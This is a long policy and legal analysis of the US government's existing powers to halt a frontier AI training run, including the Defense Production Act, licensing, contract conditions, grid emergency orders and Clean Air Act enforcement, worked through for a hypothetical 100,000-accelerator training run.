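Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles survive. The president can use its main powers without declaring an emergency, by deeming an action necessary or appropriate to "promote the national defense". That term has broadened to include energy production, homeland security, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Official guidance also mentions cyberattacks and terrorism, so an official worried about a dangerous model could easily connect it to national defense.

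Title I lets the government compel companies, usually through a *rated order*, a contract that a company must fulfill ahead of its other work. DO-rated orders go ahead of all unrated orders, and DX-rated orders go ahead of both. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used rated orders to get masks and ventilators on its own schedule. The president can also require a company to accept a contract it does not want, if it is capable of fulfilling it. But unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, the company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms of sale.

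Title I also gives the president the power to *allocate* materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what terms, "to such extent" as the president thinks necessary. The government used this power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War. The Institute for Law & AI says that no administration has used it since the end of the Cold War, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, says that both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies. Rozenshtein seems to be right at least about 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency cited the allocation power in barring exports of certain masks and gloves without its approval.

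Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The president must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting normal civilian supply. The statute requires these findings only for control of the general civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition on all Title I powers. A plan to ration AI chips across the industry would therefore need the findings, while an order for one company's computing time probably would not.

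Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and recent presidents of both parties have used it. In October 2026, President Trump announced up to $150 million for petroleum production, storage and logistics, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The government could attach safety conditions to money for chips or data centers, but a developer could avoid them by declining the money. The Defense Department has also used Title III to buy shares. In July 2025, the rare-earth company MP Materials announced that the department would buy $400 million of its shares and become its largest shareholder. A similar stake in an AI developer might give officials influence over its plans, but the company would have to agree to sell.

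Title VII has two relevant powers. Section 705 allows the president to demand information, and President Biden used it to require reports on training runs, security for model weights, and safety tests. This requirement was unusual because it was to continue indefinitely. The Commerce Department had mostly used the section for one-time surveys of an industry, and had last surveyed AI in 1994. An official could learn from such reports that the test run was on day 60 and what its tests had found, and could use this as evidence for a halt. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information is only $10,000, the cost of about two and a half minutes of the test run, although a prison sentence is also possible.

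Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over actions taken to carry out those agreements. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that rival laboratories could use it to agree on a pause, or on how fast to increase the size of training runs. This may be the most direct use of the Act to stop training, but it applies only to companies that choose to join.

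### "Production… not restriction"

When Biden relied on the DPA for the reporting rules, critics objected that the Act "is about production… not restriction". The Institute for Law & AI calls that argument "legally dubious". The objection was weak against section 705, because a duty to file reports does not restrict training. The Institute also describes two ways in which Title I might support a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order the other companies to give priority to work that did not involve dangerous models. The Institute adds that either would be a more aggressive use of Title I than any before.

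The historical record only partly supports the critics. In October 1950 the government used its new powers to ban construction of buildings for amusement and recreation, and the 2020 export rule for masks was also a restriction. In both cases, however, officials restricted one use of something scarce to save it for another, as when steel kept from dance halls could be used for tanks. A halt order based on the danger of the model would not save the chips for any particular use.

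The government's best textual reply is that the Act lets it allocate services "to such extent" as it deems necessary, and that the extent could be zero. The Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology, which might cover training. But allocating normally means dividing something up, and a court that had just read IEEPA narrowly would probably hesitate to read those three words as a power to license AI. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein quotes, describes the allocation language as the sort that executive branch lawyers insert "when no one is watching." Such drafting explains the language's breadth and might also make a judge distrust it.

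### Still in force, until December 11

Most of the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Congress extended it by about ten weeks in a stopgap spending law, changing that date to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and the president signed it on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

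According to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026), Congress needs to pass full-year spending bills or another stopgap in December to keep the government funded. Either could also extend the Act's expiring provisions again. Past practice suggests that Congress will extend them, though perhaps late. It has reauthorized provisions of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, but let them lapse in October and November 2025 and for most of a year from October 1990. During a lapse, the government could not issue rated orders, but companies could still make voluntary agreements because section 708 has no expiry date.

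A longer renewal might also narrow the Act. The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the Act to September 2031 but restrict the priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president would then have to declare an emergency before using a rated order against the test run, which is a modest obstacle because presidents declare emergencies easily.

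### The threat to Anthropic

The most serious attempt to use the DPA against an AI developer was meant to expand the government's use of the developer's model. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

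Rozenshtein separates two demands that Hegseth might have made under Title I. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of the product and that it sold no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favored the government. Requiring Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would look much more like a demand for a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. It might also violate the First Amendment by compelling the company to express values it rejects.

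The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so no court ruled on either argument. An order to stop training would require no product, existing or new, so it is further from the Act's core than either of the demands on Anthropic. The dispute also shows how the Act can work without a formal order. As Rozenshtein notes, Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. An official could use the same tactic to obtain a pause, and a company facing criminal penalties might prefer to negotiate.

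### A rated order for 60,000 accelerators

Suppose a cloud company owns the test run's 100,000 accelerators and rents them to the developer. On day 60, the Defense Department places a DX-rated order with the company for the use of 60,000 of them for 30 days. Renting out accelerators is the company's regular business, so it can't refuse the order by saying it doesn't supply that service. That objection would be much stronger if the developer owned the chips and used them only for its own research.

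The cloud company must break its agreement with the developer, and the Act protects it from liability for doing so. A job spread across 100,000 chips cannot keep running when only 40,000 remain, so the developer's engineers save a checkpoint, stop the job, reconfigure it for the smaller cluster and restart it. All of this is legal because the order contains nothing about the model, the weights or the training.

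The developer still needed 6 million accelerator-days (100,000 accelerators × 60 days at the original pace). If the work scales perfectly, the developer completes 1.2 million during the order and the remaining 4.8 million in the 48 days after getting the chips back, so the run ends on day 138 instead of day 120. If the government kept the chips until the run ended, the run would take 150 days from the start of the order and finish on day 210.

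| | Until day 60 | During the rated order |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators training the model | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Accelerators working for the government | 0 | 60,000 |
| Developer's daily cost | $6 million | $2.4 million |
| Government's daily cost | $0 | $3.6 million |

The government pays $108 million for its 30 days. The developer's total computing bill barely changes, since it pays for the same work over a longer period, although an 18-day delay could hurt it in other ways. The developer can shorten the delay by renting 60,000 accelerators elsewhere, because a rated order gives the government the use of particular resources and leaves the developer free to use any others it can find.

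To stop the run completely, the government would have to order all 100,000 accelerators and do the same wherever the developer moved the run. It would also need a use for them, because Commerce Department regulations forbid using rated orders to obtain more of an item than the buyer needs. A real need, such as simulations for an urgent cyber defense program, would make the order fairly safe in court. If the chips sat idle, or if officials had said publicly that they wanted the model stopped, the developer could argue that the contract was a pretext. The government would reply that the president decides what promotes the national defense. That argument is reasonable when the president is choosing between two military needs, but much weaker when the contract's purpose is to keep the developer from using the chips.

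### Acting without a statute

If none of these laws is sufficient, a president might claim constitutional power to halt the run. The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from cutting off military supplies. The administration relied on the president's powers as chief executive and commander in chief. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the order was invalid because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

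The DPA was part of that dispute. At the time it included a power to requisition property, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using that power and called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress later let the title containing the power lapse.

Lower courts and later justices have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which ranks presidential power by its relation to Congress. The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events. The president's power is weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's expressed or implied will. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had followed none of them.

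The government would argue that a halt order falls in the zone of twilight, since no federal statute forbids the president to stop a training run. It could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court upheld President Carter's and President Reagan's handling of claims against Iran partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. But there is no comparable history of presidents shutting down private computers. The developer would reply that Congress has authorized emergency control of private business many times, always with conditions: IEEPA requires a foreign interest, section 606 a navigational use, and the DPA a defense need. An order that ignored those conditions would resemble Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which the Court struck down.

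The president's own constitutional power is greatest in responding to a sudden attack. If a half-trained model were already breaking into military networks, a court would be unlikely to order the government to let it continue, even if no statute had yet been found to authorize stopping it. A 60-day halt based on a forecast of what the model might do on day 120 would be much closer to the steel case, which the government lost even though it predicted grave harm to national security.

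## Licenses, government contracts and voluntary agreements

A president who wants to stop a lawful activity has to find a law that authorizes stopping it. An agency that licenses the activity is in a much stronger position because it can suspend the license, which makes it illegal to carry on. A *license condition* is a requirement that the holder must keep meeting, such as a staffing rule or a duty to report accidents. Failure to meet any condition is a possible ground for a halt.

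Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must normally give a license holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before suspending the license. It may skip both steps if the holder acted willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

### Suspending a reactor and a robotaxi

Running a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under section 2.202 of its rules, the NRC can suspend a license with immediate effect if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that a violation was willful. On March 31, 1987, it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where there had been no accident, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

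A company that receives such an order can demand a hearing and ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect. It must support that request with evidence that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. The NRC's staff must then show "adequate evidence", meaning reasonably trustworthy information that would convince a cautious person that the charges are true and the order necessary. This is close to the standard for an arrest and well below what the staff would need to win the full hearing. To reopen Peach Bottom, its operator had to submit a plan for running the plant safely and get the NRC's approval. The NRC let the first of the two reactors restart in April 1989, more than two years after the order.

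California's Department of Motor Vehicles used a similar power against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and driverless commercial service, effective immediately, after determining that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise at first disputed the misrepresentation finding. The department left in place a separate permit for testing with a human safety driver.

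The department could act on its own finding, without first proving its case to a judge. It set no end date, gave Cruise a list of steps to complete, and said it would reinstate the permits only once it was satisfied. Cruise had still not recovered its driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

In both regimes, delay works against the operator because the activity stays stopped until the regulator agrees to a restart. The regulators also acted on conduct that was easy to understand, and being able to do so may be the most useful feature of licensing for AI. Under a license, proof that a developer lied about a test result or left its monitoring system unstaffed could be enough to stop a training run, and either is much easier to prove than what a half-trained model will be able to do.

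### Executive Order 14409

No US law requires a license to train an AI model. Perez notes that state AI statutes instead require reporting, assessment or disclosure.

President Trump's main order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, explicitly avoids creating a license. Signed on June 2, 2026 and published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), it required officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, based on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days,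 according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), but the White House withdrew it in May after the president raised concerns about competition with China.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the framework provisions authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models, but this gives developers limited protection. Officials cannot cite those provisions as authority for a license, but section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one such power, export control, against Anthropic ten days after the order. A developer also could not enforce section 3(c) in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government, and the president can amend the order at any time.

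The order contains no penalty for not participating. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. More fundamentally, the access period leads up to a release, so a model can finish training before any review starts.

### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the finished framework to leading AI companies at the White House in early August. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it, so its contents are known only from press reports. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that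 the capability and risk criteria were not clearly defined. The framework appears not to cover models with openly available weights.

Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early checkpoints, so the review would not cover most of a training run. During the review, the model would reportedly be held in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. A company that accepted those terms might have to suspend further work on the model for up to 30 days, but only after the main training was over.

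The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president in a letter of September 9 to release the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covers and who has access to the text.

### Is it licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. In his view, no single measure amounts to licensing, but the government now sets the standards for powerful models, decides who gets early access, and approves release dates. The export order against Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused.

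The main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI launched the model only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Lee (2026) had already drawn the same conclusion as Conner in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes, also drew that conclusion.

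Critics at a left-leaning think tank and a free-market one agree, but they are interpreting the same few events. Conner infers that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, especially given the export bureau's later warning to companies outside the review, but OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with a large customer or shared some of the government's concern.

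The informal system also lacks the feature of licensing that matters most for a halt, which is legal force. When the NRC suspends a license, running the reactor becomes illegal for that reason alone. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 anyway, officials would have needed some other law to stop it, and the export order behind the threat had serious legal weaknesses. For developers, the informal system is in some ways worse than a license, because it has no published standard and no appeal. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

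Conner's argument is therefore persuasive about the release of the most advanced closed models, but it doesn't extend to training. When the government withdrew one company's models and delayed another's, both companies had already finished them.

### What a developer can agree to

The delay of GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, during which selected partners could use the model. Perez writes that OpenAI complied under protest and that the delay rested on voluntary agreements. These go back to August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

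The agreements are probably a better explanation of how the government came to know the model than of why OpenAI waited. The first two let the government receive major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agreeing to let officials test a model does not commit a developer to wait for their approval, and the description includes nothing about stopping a training run. Testing could still lead to a halt indirectly if a developer shared a checkpoint and officials found something that also alarmed the company.

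The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does cover training. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during both training and deployment.
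- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements. It mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

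The companies later agreed that by December 31, 2026, each would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, complete a 120-day training run, and receive the first report afterwards without missing a deadline.

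Even a prompt and damning report would not stop a run by itself. The auditor assesses the controls but has no power under the accord to suspend training. The board committee is better placed to stop a run because directors can instruct management, but any halt would be the company's own decision.

| Arrangement | What the government gains if the developer agrees | What happens if the developer refuses |
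|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 framework | Up to 30 days with a nearly finished model | The order sets no penalty; agencies may turn to other laws |
| Testing agreements | Access to major new models before and after release | Officials lose early access and have to judge the model from outside |
| Request to delay a release | Time for review while only selected partners use the model | The release is lawful unless another law forbids it |
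| White House Accord | Company-run controls on training and deployment, with outside audits | The president can criticize the company but has no sanction under the accord |

### Conditions in federal contracts

A contract can make a voluntary promise enforceable. The Institute for Law & AI ranks conditions on federal funding among the more promising existing tools for overseeing frontier AI. Arnold & Porter expects that standards from the voluntary framework may become procurement requirements. OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework includes a "procurement gate", which would presumably tie government purchases to compliance. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) lists the gate among requirements that depend on prerequisites the proposal does not state.

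The president's power to set such conditions comes mainly from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, a 1949 statute meant to make government purchasing economical and efficient. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), a federal appeals court allowed President Carter to require large contractors to follow wage and price guidelines, because it found the requirement closely enough connected to the cost of government purchases. But when President Biden ordered contractors in 2021 to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, three appeals courts found that the order probably exceeded the statute. A fourth sided with the government before Biden ended the requirement.

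Under these rulings, agencies should be fairly safe in setting conditions on the model they are buying, such as test results, security for the weights, or a working shutdown procedure. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 already directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. A condition that the supplier stop training a different model would be much harder to defend, and no agency has imposed one. The government could argue that a developer that loses control of its next model will be an unreliable supplier of the current one. That argument has some force, but the vaccine order also rested on a claim about keeping contractors reliable, and most of the appeals courts rejected it.

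The government has much more control if it is paying for the training. A standard clause in federal contracts allows the contracting officer to issue a *stop-work order*, which suspends all or part of the work for up to 90 days. The officer doesn't have to show that the work is dangerous. But the clause covers only work that the contract calls for, so an order under a contract for access to a chatbot couldn't stop the developer from training the next model. The government may also have to compensate the contractor for the added cost.

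A developer can avoid all these conditions by giving up the contract. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is small compared with the cost of frontier training. But giving up a contract can also put a developer's other business at risk. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation threatened Anthropic's business with other defense contractors, although it did not prohibit the company from training models.

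### The test run without a license

The government could not stop the test run on day 60 by suspending a license, because training does not require one. If training did require a license, on terms like the NRC's, an official with adequate evidence of a serious safety violation could halt the run that day, and the 100,000 accelerators would stay idle until the developer satisfied the regulator. The official could act even if the developer employed no foreign nationals and the military had no competing use for the chips.

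Under the voluntary framework, the developer could ask on day 60 whether its unfinished model is likely to qualify as a covered frontier model, but it would not have to act on the answer. Officials have reportedly asked for models that are nearly ready to launch, so their review would probably begin around day 120, after the developer had spent the full $720 million. If the developer had signed the accord, its monitoring team might raise an alarm earlier, and its board could then order a pause.

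Suppose instead that the developer has a $200 million contract to supply an existing model to the Defense Department, and expects a $40 million profit from it. Officials threaten to end the contract unless the developer pauses the test run for 30 days. The pause would cost $180 million in idle chips, so on these figures the developer would do better to lose the contract. It might accept a pause of up to six days, which would cost $36 million, or a longer one if it feared a designation like Anthropic's.

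An agency with suitable legal authority and an appropriation from Congress could also contract to pay the developer to keep the chips idle for 30 days. Unlike an informal promise, the contract would give the government a legal claim if the developer restarted early. But the usual remedy for breach is money, so a developer that valued the finished model highly enough could still restart the run and pay the damages.

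## Electricity, permits and other controls on data centers

Training a model does not require a license, but a data center needs permits and a very large, uninterrupted supply of electricity. Its chips also overheat within minutes if the cooling fails. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators is much harder to move than a model's weights, which an employee can copy onto a drive. The cluster's lease, utility contract and permit applications also show who runs it.

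Such sites are also hard to hide. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued Elon Musk's company xAI over the gas turbines powering one of its data centers. Using aerial photographs, it counted 27 turbines on March 3, 2026 and 33 on April 14. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) estimates that the first 27 could power 400,000 homes. At that rate, the test run's 140 megawatts would supply about 113,000 homes.

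Most legal powers over data centers concern building them. Zoning, grid connection and construction permits all come before a site opens, so refusing one can delay future training but can't stop a run in progress. To do that, an official needs power over the site's operation, such as the authority to cut its electricity or shut down polluting equipment.

### Cutting off large users in Texas

The Texas Legislature passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to manage growing demand from large electricity users. One provision is known as a "kill switch" because it lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect data centers remotely when the grid is under extreme stress, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The trigger is *firm load shed*, meaning controlled blackouts of customers who normally have guaranteed supply. Before a utility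 connects a large site to the transmission network, it must have a protocol, and any necessary equipment, for curtailing the site during those blackouts. The rule covers only sites connected after December 31, 2025, and exempts some critical industrial and natural gas facilities.

A second provision can take effect slightly earlier in a shortage. It applies to customers that requested a new or expanded connection for a site of more than 75 megawatts and have backup generators able to meet at least half the site's demand. The state's utility commission may lower the 75-megawatt threshold. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can have the utility require such a customer to either run its generators or reduce its load, and an operator that wants to keep training will run the generators.

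Neither provision depends on what the customer does with the electricity. When the grid has power to spare, ERCOT could not use them against a training run, however dangerous the model.

### Federal emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary require "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of power plants. The Department of Energy used it several times in 2026 to reduce the strain that data centers put on the grid.

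On January 24, the Department of Energy authorized ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites until January 27 (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). Backup generators ran in Florida under three more orders in February, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). The department then issued similar orders to PJM, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. One covered a heat wave from June 30 to July 3 (The Energy Mag, *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave*, 2026), and the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists another on October 12.

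The order for May 18 to 20 shows how narrow these powers are. PJM expected unusually hot weather to leave it with less than 5,800 megawatts of reserves. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) let PJM call on backup generators only as a last resort, just before or during a Level 3 emergency. Rolling blackouts may occur at that level, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026). The order exempted generators at hospitals, defense sites and other critical facilities.

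These orders are the closest the federal government came to curtailing AI data centers in 2026. They required the sites to switch on equipment, and a data center that complies draws less power from the grid but keeps computing.

In September 2026, a federal appeals court limited how the Department of Energy can use section 202(c). The department had ordered an aging coal plant in Michigan to stay open after its owner, the state and the regional grid operator had all agreed to close it. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) puts the resulting losses at over $100 million within months. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), the court held that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply, and that the risk must call for immediate action by the department rather than the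 states. The court also said that the department's broader reading would invite frequent federal interventions and threaten the stability of the energy market (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

The statute also lists "other causes" of an emergency, and an official might argue that a dangerous model is one. That argument would probably fail after the Michigan ruling, because a model's capabilities do not leave anyone short of electricity. The wartime clause would not help much either. It removes the need to find an emergency, but the secretary can still only order that electricity be supplied, not that a customer stop using it.

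A different provision, section 215A, would suit a case in which a model was attacking the grid. If the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include imminent danger of a cyberattack, the secretary may order owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure to take protective measures for up to 15 days. The government could argue that a data center on the transmission network is such a user. Of the electricity powers considered here, this is the only one that a model's actions could trigger, but there must be a threat to the grid.

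### The turbines in Southaven

Many AI developers generate power on site because they can install turbines faster than a utility can connect them to the grid. Under the Clean Air Act, a new plant that emits enough pollution needs a permit before construction and must stay within the permit's limits while it runs. If it has no permit, the government or members of the public can ask a court to order it to stop.

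The NAACP's lawsuit is the main recent attempt to use this power against an AI data center. In July 2025, xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to install gas turbines in Southaven, a mile from its Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee. The regulator replied that the turbines needed no permit because they would sit on trailers and stay for less than a year. The first 18 were powering the data center by November. The total reached 57 by June 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

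In May 2026, the NAACP asked a federal court to keep the turbines off until xAI had permits and pollution controls. It sought a *preliminary injunction*, an order that requires or forbids conduct until the case is decided. In ruling on such a request, a court considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how the harms to the two sides compare, and what the public interest requires. The NAACP cited the health effects of nitrogen oxides and fine particles on its members, some of whom live less than a mile from the turbines.

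The federal government sided with xAI, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*. In October, xAI told an appeals court that the US military relied on its model Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict. These claims matter most to the last two parts of the test for an injunction. Because of them, a judge could accept that the turbines were illegal and still hesitate to order them shut down.

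On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI over gas turbines in Mississippi. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The ruling does not require any turbine to stop, but it shows that private plaintiffs can seek a shutdown that neither the state regulator nor the president wants.

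### Sixty days under section 303

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can act much faster in a pollution emergency. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act applies when the agency has evidence that a source presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment. The EPA normally has to ask a court to stop the pollution, but it can issue its own order if a lawsuit would take too long. It must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. The order takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days, or longer if the EPA sues within that time.

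In May 2021, the EPA used this power to make the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands pause all operations after accidents sprayed oil droplets on nearby homes. Turbines running without a permit would usually be a less obvious emergency. The EPA would need evidence, beyond the missing permit, that their emissions were endangering people now.

### Zoning and moratoria

Cities and counties can often block a new data center, but they have much less power over one that is already running. Zoning changes generally don't apply to existing lawful uses. Texas counties have no general zoning power, so a site outside city limits may not be subject to any zoning rules. If new zoning in a Texas city would force a business out, a 2023 state law entitles the business to compensation or time to recover its investment.

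In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers after residents opposed a large project. Several Georgia counties, including Coweta and DeKalb, also paused new applications that year. None of these moratoria shut down a working site, and all had fixed terms that have since run out unless the local governments renewed them.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national moratorium in March 2026 in S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which has not become law. The bill would ban "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers" from the day it took effect. It covers sites used to develop or operate AI models at scale, as well as sites of more than 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or high-powered server racks. The test run's site would be covered because it is used to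 develop AI models at scale, regardless of its power capacity or equipment.

But the bill does not ban operating a data center, so the test run could continue. The bill does not define "upgrading", which might cause some difficulty. Replacing a failed accelerator with an identical one is a repair in ordinary language. Installing newer chips or more racks would probably be an upgrade, since the bill counts server racks as part of the data center. The bill would have a greater effect at a site where a developer trains in finished buildings while contractors put up more, because construction under way could not "proceed".

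Only Congress could end the moratorium, and only by enacting laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release, spread the economic gains to workers, and let affected communities reject new data centers. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. The bill sets no fines for violations, but the energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. Inspectors would check for construction, and the required reports cover matters such as energy, water, finances and wages, not what the models can do.

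S. 4214 would also ban exports of chips for AI data centers or large-scale AI training to countries without comparable laws. This would make the moratorium harder to avoid by building abroad, although developers could still use chips already there.

### The test run in a blackout

Suppose the Texas site joined the grid in 2026, and on day 60 of the run a winter storm forces ERCOT to order six hours of controlled blackouts. The utility cuts the site's power, and the idle chips cost the developer $1.5 million (six hours at $250,000 an hour). Delaying the run by a week would take 28 such blackouts.

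If the site has 70 megawatts of backup generation, the developer can keep half the accelerators running. It loses the equivalent of three hours' work, or $750,000, not counting fuel or the time needed to reconfigure the job. If gas turbines on site can supply the full 140 megawatts, the blackout need not interrupt training.

An official who wanted to keep the site without power for longer would therefore have to deal with both the grid and the turbines, through different agencies and different laws. If the turbines averaged about 18 megawatts, like xAI's, eight would power the site. Stan gives the maximum civil penalty as $124,426 a day for each violation. If the turbines had no permits and each counted as one violation, the developer would face up to about $1 million a day. That is a sixth of what it already spends on computing, so a developer in a hurry might choose to pay the penalty.

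An injunction or an EPA order under section 303 would be more effective. A section 303 order lasting the full 60 days would cost the developer $360 million in idle chips if it had no other source of power. But the order would apply to the emissions, so the developer could keep training if the grid could supply the whole site.

The developer could also move the run to another cluster, because existing electricity and pollution laws apply site by site. Perez warns that stopping an AI system at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and proposes an emergency power to order interruption at the infrastructure layer. Moving the run would no longer help if that power covered every cluster the developer could use.

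### Pollution as a pretext

Suppose the head of the EPA says publicly that the test run must not reach day 120, and a week later orders the turbines powering it to shut down. The developer would argue that the agency was using a pollution law to regulate AI, which Congress had never authorized it to do.

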